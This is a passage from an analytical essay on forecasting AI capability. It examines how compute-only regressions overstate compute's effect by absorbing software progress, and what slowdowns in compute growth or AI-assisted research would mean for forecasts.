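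One commenter replied that the method might not make this mistake, because the dataset contains many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with equal compute, the regression should find no algorithmic progress.

The commenter's argument works for a regression on Transformers alone. It works less well for a regression that covers 2012 to 2023 with one set of exponents and a steady yearly rate of improvement, because that regression spreads a single change of architecture over the whole period. Versions of the regression with changing exponents predicted held-out models about equally well, so that study's data can't show which version is right.

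Scale dependence could considerably change how that study divides credit between compute and software. The study covers a million-fold growth in compute. With δ = 0.33, the joint gain over that range would be about 2 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude that the study attributes to software. Crediting that gain to compute would raise compute's share from 58% to about 78%. This calculation is rough because the two studies measure software against different reference models.

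Crediting compute with algorithmic gains that grow with scale doesn't explain much of the overstatement for recent models. The factor of 2.2 is measured against the slope within the LLaMA families, which are all Transformers, so the baseline already includes the Transformer's better scaling. Attributing the remaining excess to compute in the same way would require evidence that innovations since LLaMA also help more at larger scale. The flat slope of LLaMA 3.1 gives no sign of this.

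Mixture of experts and training models to reason may both be such innovations. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning probably works better with scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models reach their limits sooner. But it acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

### Compute for experiments

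More compute may also help researchers discover better algorithms, which would make software a mediator between compute and capability. This benefit takes time to appear, whereas a steeper scaling curve helps the next training run.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to discover 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimate for each innovation is the total compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a full model.

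The compute used to develop the other innovations rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Performance per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

This supports a link between compute and discovery, but doesn't show that the discoveries required so much compute. Barnett calculated that about half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The compute used in experiments per innovation has also grown more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs. Under an actual limit, researchers might have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

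On the other hand, the figures cover only successful, published experiments. They leave out failed ideas, the earlier work each innovation built on, and most later large-scale tests. These omissions may be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Other studies found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

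Laboratories spend heavily on experiments, which suggests they consider them useful. But the marginal value of these experiments is unknown, as is how far more researchers could make up for less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to measure this substitution from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

Experimental compute matters more when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson summarises research by the *Rethinking LLM Advancement* group and argues that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. In the group's small experiments, innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Innovations meant for large models made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as model size increased, so a researcher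 with little compute might have rejected them.

A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that a gain can vary with scale and still be predictable. If small experiments show that a new method improves faster with scale than existing ones, researchers can expect it to do better at large scale even if it does worse at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, detected the Transformer's better exponent with models of under 30 million parameters. But they already knew which architecture to test, whereas a laboratory has to choose among many candidates whose trends may not hold at larger scale.

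Forethought adds that larger compute budgets make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning. If its true advantage is small, a poor first implementation will hide it. If Transformers had not been discovered until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. Growth in compute may therefore lead to discoveries even when the number of experiments stays the same.

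### How far the evidence can be trusted

The LSTM experiments used no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on extrapolating a curve by five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves matched to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In the first version of their paper, they estimated a 6,930-fold gain and attributed 91% of the gain at the 2025 frontier to the two scale-dependent changes. The finding that these changes matter most is more stable than the estimate of the total gain.

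The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and independent studies have found exponents close to the one measured here, but there is very little comparable work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but better settings for the LSTM could still exist. As a precedent, they note that researchers long thought a simple optimiser was much worse than the usual one for Transformers, until a study closed most of the gap by choosing a better batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model).

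Earlier studies differ on whether architecture affects the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study that found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between Transformers and a mixed design. Their own models had a context of only 128 tokens, which may hide some of the Transformer's advantage on long texts.

The experiments also leave out a lot of recent progress. A critic of Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including an optimiser called Muon that the critic considers worth a factor of 2 by itself. A co-author replied that the paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023. The paper also excludes post-training and doesn't test better data experimentally. Progress at a fixed small scale has also continued, with a gain of roughly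 1.6-fold per year in the NanoGPT speedrun.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence probably explains part of the measured progress, but notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on larger training runs should have slowed in that year. Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause of the improvement. This weakens the case that scale-dependent algorithms are the main recent cause, but it is little evidence either way about the role of compute for experiments, which may have kept growing while the largest training runs did not.

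Finally, growth in compute may have influenced which algorithms researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the field developed methods suited to large models because it expected to train them. If compute budgets had stayed fixed, researchers would have had more reason to improve small models, as some academic groups still do. They might then have achieved more than the 20-fold gain estimated at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If so, the comparison between small and large budgets overstates how much of the historical progress depended on growing compute.

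## What does the bias do to forecasts of AI capability?

A compute-only regression can forecast capability accurately even when its slope is far too steep. In the simplified example from earlier, compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and software by 0.5. The fitted slope was 1.83 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, although the true slope with a fixed recipe was 1. The fitted slope will still predict next year's gain correctly if both trends continue, because the excess slope accounts for the gain from software. The table shows what happens if either trend changes.

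| What happens next | Compute growth | Software growth | Forecast gain (log-odds a year) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Compute growth halves | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Compute stops growing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Software stalls | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Compute growth doubles alone | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

More generally, let compute grow by g′ orders of magnitude a year and software by s′, in place of the old rates g and s. The regression predicts a yearly gain of k(1 + s/g)g′, while the true gain is k(g′ + s′). Subtracting one from the other gives

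forecast error = k(s · g′/g − s′)

The bias causes no forecast error as long as software progress and compute growth keep their old ratio, even if both slow down. If compute growth slows and software progress doesn't, the overly steep slope estimated for compute makes the forecast too low. The forecast is too high if software progress stalls or compute growth speeds up alone.

These errors build up over time. In the example, capability rose by 5.5 log-odds in five years. If compute growth then halved, the regression would predict that the next 5.5 log-odds would take ten years, but they would take about seven.

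Correcting the slope without adding a software term makes the forecast worse. An analyst who used k = 1 and no software term would predict a gain of 0.6 log-odds a year, little more than half the true gain if both trends continue. The lower slope is suitable for predicting the result of a single larger run with today's algorithms and data, but a forecast over several years also needs an assumption about software.

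### When software depends on compute

The table is based on the assumption that software growth stays the same when compute growth changes. If software gains depend entirely on compute for experiments, halving compute growth also halves software growth. Compute then adds 0.3 a year and software adds 0.25, so the true gain is 0.55, the same as the regression's forecast. If only half of software growth depends on compute, the true gain is 0.675.

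The six models in the example fit all three cases equally well, so the forecast for a slowdown depends on a judgement about what causes software progress. Algorithms whose gains grow with scale would also move the answer towards 0.55.

The effect would take time to appear, since developers could still use ideas from earlier experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software growth adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life of months, because research inputs are growing so quickly. The lag would matter for a forecast of next year's models but hardly at all for one of 2035.

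### GPT-5 and the models that followed GPT-4

Until 2025, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. At that rate, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer. OpenAI instead used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a compute-only fit would have predicted a weaker model. The frontier slope derived earlier from the figures of Ho and colleagues is about 0.37 index units each time compute grows by a factor of e. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on their index. The ratio between the two models' compute is uncertain, but if GPT-5 used half as much, the fit predicts a score of about 1.8. GPT-5 scored 2.65. Any positive slope predicts a lower score from less compute, so the fit gets the direction wrong whatever the exact ratio was.

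Separating the effects of compute and software barely improves the prediction in this case. With the slope from within model families, 0.168, halving compute lowers the prediction by 0.12 units, and half a year of average software progress raises it by 0.15, to 2.12. That is still far too low because GPT-4.5's training recipe was old for its release date. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that scored 2.28, but did not train GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 therefore includes more than six months' worth of average software progress.

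Epoch AI uses rough costs to show the size of that step. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, or perhaps $200 million and $2 million for a model like GPT-4.5. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's performance with only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare, given the competition.

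A comparison over a longer period is fairer to both methods. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI includes o3 among these models. OpenAI released o3 about 2.1 years after GPT-4, and it scored 0.91 units higher. The table compares that gain with three forecasts based on the slopes and growth rates above.

| Method | Gain from GPT-4 to o3 (index units) |
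|---|---|
| Compute-only slope, with three times GPT-4's compute | 0.4 |
| Compute-only slope, with compute growing fivefold a year | 1.2 |
| Within-family slope plus yearly software gain, with three times GPT-4's compute | 0.8 |
| Actual gain | 0.9 |

The forecast with separate terms for compute and software does best, although this isn't a true test, because Ho and colleagues estimated the software gain partly from models of the same period. Of the two compute-only forecasts, one is too high and the other too low. Compute grew fivefold a year in the largest training runs, but those runs often didn't produce the most capable models. Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best models from Meta's competitors. An analyst who fits a slope to the most capable models and then applies the compute growth rate of the largest ones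 is mixing two different series.

OpenAI's total compute didn't fall along with the compute used for GPT-5's final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. A regression on that spending would at least have predicted an improvement. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that software progresses without compute, since OpenAI may have needed the additional experiments to make the smaller run work so well.

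### Forecasts that assumed too little software progress

A forecast can include software progress explicitly and still underestimate it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a report on when developers might build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the training compute required from several "biological anchors", such as the computation done by a human brain over a lifetime or by the whole of evolution, and projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median estimate for transformative AI was around 2050.

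The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. This was slower than the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers in the same year, and much slower than the 8.4 months later estimated for language models. Suppose a system needs a million times more effective compute than today's largest training run provides, and actual compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. If software halves the requirement every two and a half years, developers reach that level in 8.3 years. If it halves the requirement every 8.4 months, they take 5.8 years. It is too early to know whether the report's median forecast of 2050 is right, but assuming faster software progress would have made it earlier.

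This error differs from omitted-variable bias, because Cotra didn't infer the effect of compute from a slope that also included the effect of software progress. An analyst who did would have counted some software progress without knowing it. The biological-anchors method treats compute and software separately, so underestimating software progress directly biases the forecast.

Extrapolating capability over time avoids both problems, since it needs no compute coefficient or separate software rate. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line to frontier scores up to the start of September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The line fell slightly below the actual scores. They deliberately started the forecast at the least favourable point, just before the first reasoning models, so the small miss is encouraging. But the forecast uses only past scores and their dates,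 so it would have stayed the same even if a developer had announced in September 2024 that it would halve its compute growth.

A similar forecast from January 2026 appeared too low within weeks. Cotra had predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time they take a skilled person, that the best AI model would complete half the time by the end of the year. The leading model then managed tasks of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Allowing for a possible acceleration, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the five-hour model, reached about 12 hours, when the trend since 2019 implied about 6.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative. However, the 12-hour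 figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark contained few tasks that long.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues used their model of time horizons to forecast the effects of slower compute growth. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took future spending from the company's projections to 2030. Under these projections, compute grows at roughly its previous rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Because software depends wholly on compute in the model, growth in the logarithm of the time horizon slows proportionally.

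The model predicts that AI agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

These delays depend heavily on the assumption about software. Whitfill and colleagues measured a slope of 0.454 within model families, meaning that a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Together with their estimate of 3.5-fold yearly algorithmic progress and the historical doubling time of seven months, this implies that compute grew about 3.9-fold a year and contributed about half of the progress. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time would rise to 14 months in their model, where software progress slows along with compute.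 If software instead continued at its old pace, the doubling time would rise to only about 9.4 months.

An appendix moves slightly towards the second case by also letting the number of researchers contribute. If OpenAI kept expanding its staff 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute grows much faster than staff.

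In another appendix, Whitfill and colleagues considered that the benefit of additional compute seemed to shrink slightly at the top of the range within the model families. Allowing for this raised the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven. They had data from only two families, so the pattern could easily be an accident of those models, but the size of the change shows how sensitive a long forecast is to a slight decline in the benefit of compute.

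*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicted a milder slowdown, in which limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. In the simplified example, this prediction lies between 0.55 and 0.8. The paper also predicted that AI systems would take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress again. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming that compute is the bottleneck, and they say that their model holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

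Mertens and colleagues also infer that frontier progress may slow if developers can't keep scaling up, because compute accounts for so much of frontier performance in their data. The direction of this inference is sound, but their 80% to 90% figure is compute's share of a score's level, and using it as compute's share of yearly gains would exaggerate the slowdown. Their coefficients imply that fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 0.55 log-odds a year and shared software progress adds 0.41. Halving compute growth would then reduce the yearly gain by 29%, from 0.97 to 0.69. Using the 80% to 90% figure would put the reduction at 40% to 45%.

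### Do compute and software still grow together?

Recent data suggest that capability has sped up more than compute. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and maintains the time-horizon data, updated its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 but 130.8 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated the same month, still showed frontier training compute growing fivefold a year.

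With a slope of 0.454, a tenfold increase in time horizon requires about 160 times as much effective compute. If actual compute supplies a factor of 5, software has to supply a factor of about 32. That is within Anson Ho's interval of 2 to 50 but three times Ho's best guess. The slope may also be too low for current models, since Whitfill and colleagues measured it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which don't reason at length. Either way, a compute-only fit to data up to 2025 would have predicted a doubling time of about seven months for 2026 and badly underestimated progress.

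In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth of post-training compute to last little more than a year, because by then post-training would take up much of the budget. The November 2026 figures don't yet show a slowdown.

The acceleration may be limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A forecaster who applies the recent rate of software progress to work that is hard to score is extrapolating beyond this evidence.

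The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The more serious objection is that this gap is widening, because a constant ratio would not change the growth rate. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. That is only a few months of data from one company, but it is a reason to forecast real-world performance separately from benchmark scores.

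### AI systems as a source of software progress

AI systems that do research could speed up software progress without any change in training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, with wide uncertainty.

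In the simplified example, if compute growth didn't speed up, software would have to grow by 1.6 orders of magnitude a year to double the yearly gain from 1.1 to 2.2. That is more than three times the old rate of software growth, yet the compute-only forecast would still be 1.1. Outsiders can't check how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from compute, AI labour or other causes, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

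Tom Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks must be wrong if additional AI labour roughly doubled the speed of progress before compute became a bottleneck. But he says compute could still become limiting later, and progress might slow if it depends on algorithms that help only at ever larger scales. He also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, and would have happened without more research effort.

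By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

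A compute-only regression might therefore still forecast Google's models fairly well while underestimating Anthropic's. But the two accounts may differ less than they seem. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported in late November 2026. Companies also have different reasons to emphasise or play down such help, and neither account comes from an experiment that varied compute and AI labour separately.

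### What a forecaster should report

A forecast should state separate growth assumptions for compute and software, and say how much software progress would slow if compute growth did. It should also give a range for the slope, and pair each value with a software growth rate that together with it reproduces past progress. Combining the lowest slope with the lowest software rate would imply that models improved more slowly than they did.

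The table uses figures from Ho and colleagues to show which assumptions matter most. In their data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year while compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. The table uses the slopes for their LLaMA 3.1 and LLaMA 2 families as the range and sets software growth to reproduce the 0.55 units. It then halves compute growth on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.1-fold a year. Growth would be slightly faster, at 2.4-fold a year, if the only change were that training runs stopped getting longer.

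| Slope | Past software gain (units a year) | New yearly gain if software is unaffected | If half of software growth depends on compute | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.168 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The choice of slope changes the forecast by at most 0.06 units a year, while the assumption about software changes it by 0.12 to 0.18. For a moderate slowdown, evidence on what drives software is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a more precise slope.

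Small yearly differences also become large when converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit on their index is associated with a time horizon about 40 times as long, with an R-squared of 0.85. Growth of 0.55 units a year would therefore lengthen the horizon about 440-fold over three years. If compute growth halved, the horizon would lengthen about 110-fold under the middle slope if software progress is unaffected, and about 21-fold if software progress depends wholly on compute. Ho and colleagues project a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This projection assumes that the trend continues, and they warn that it does not account for what drives the trend.

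Forecasters should also specify whether they mean compute for the final training run or for experiments, and give separate figures for each. OpenAI's final training run shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while its spending on research compute rose, so "compute growth" could have been negative or strongly positive in the same year, depending on the measure. If Whitfill and colleagues' model is right, stopping growth in training compute alone would cut the growth of time horizons by only about half, because experiments would continue to improve the software.

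Forecasters should test their method on dates when the old relationship broke down, as Ho and colleagues did with September 2024. A compute-only regression and a model with separate terms both predict 1.1 log-odds a year in the example when growth is steady, so a test that covers only those years can't distinguish them. The period from late 2024 to 2026 is more useful because the most capable models improved quickly while their training compute grew slowly for part of that time.
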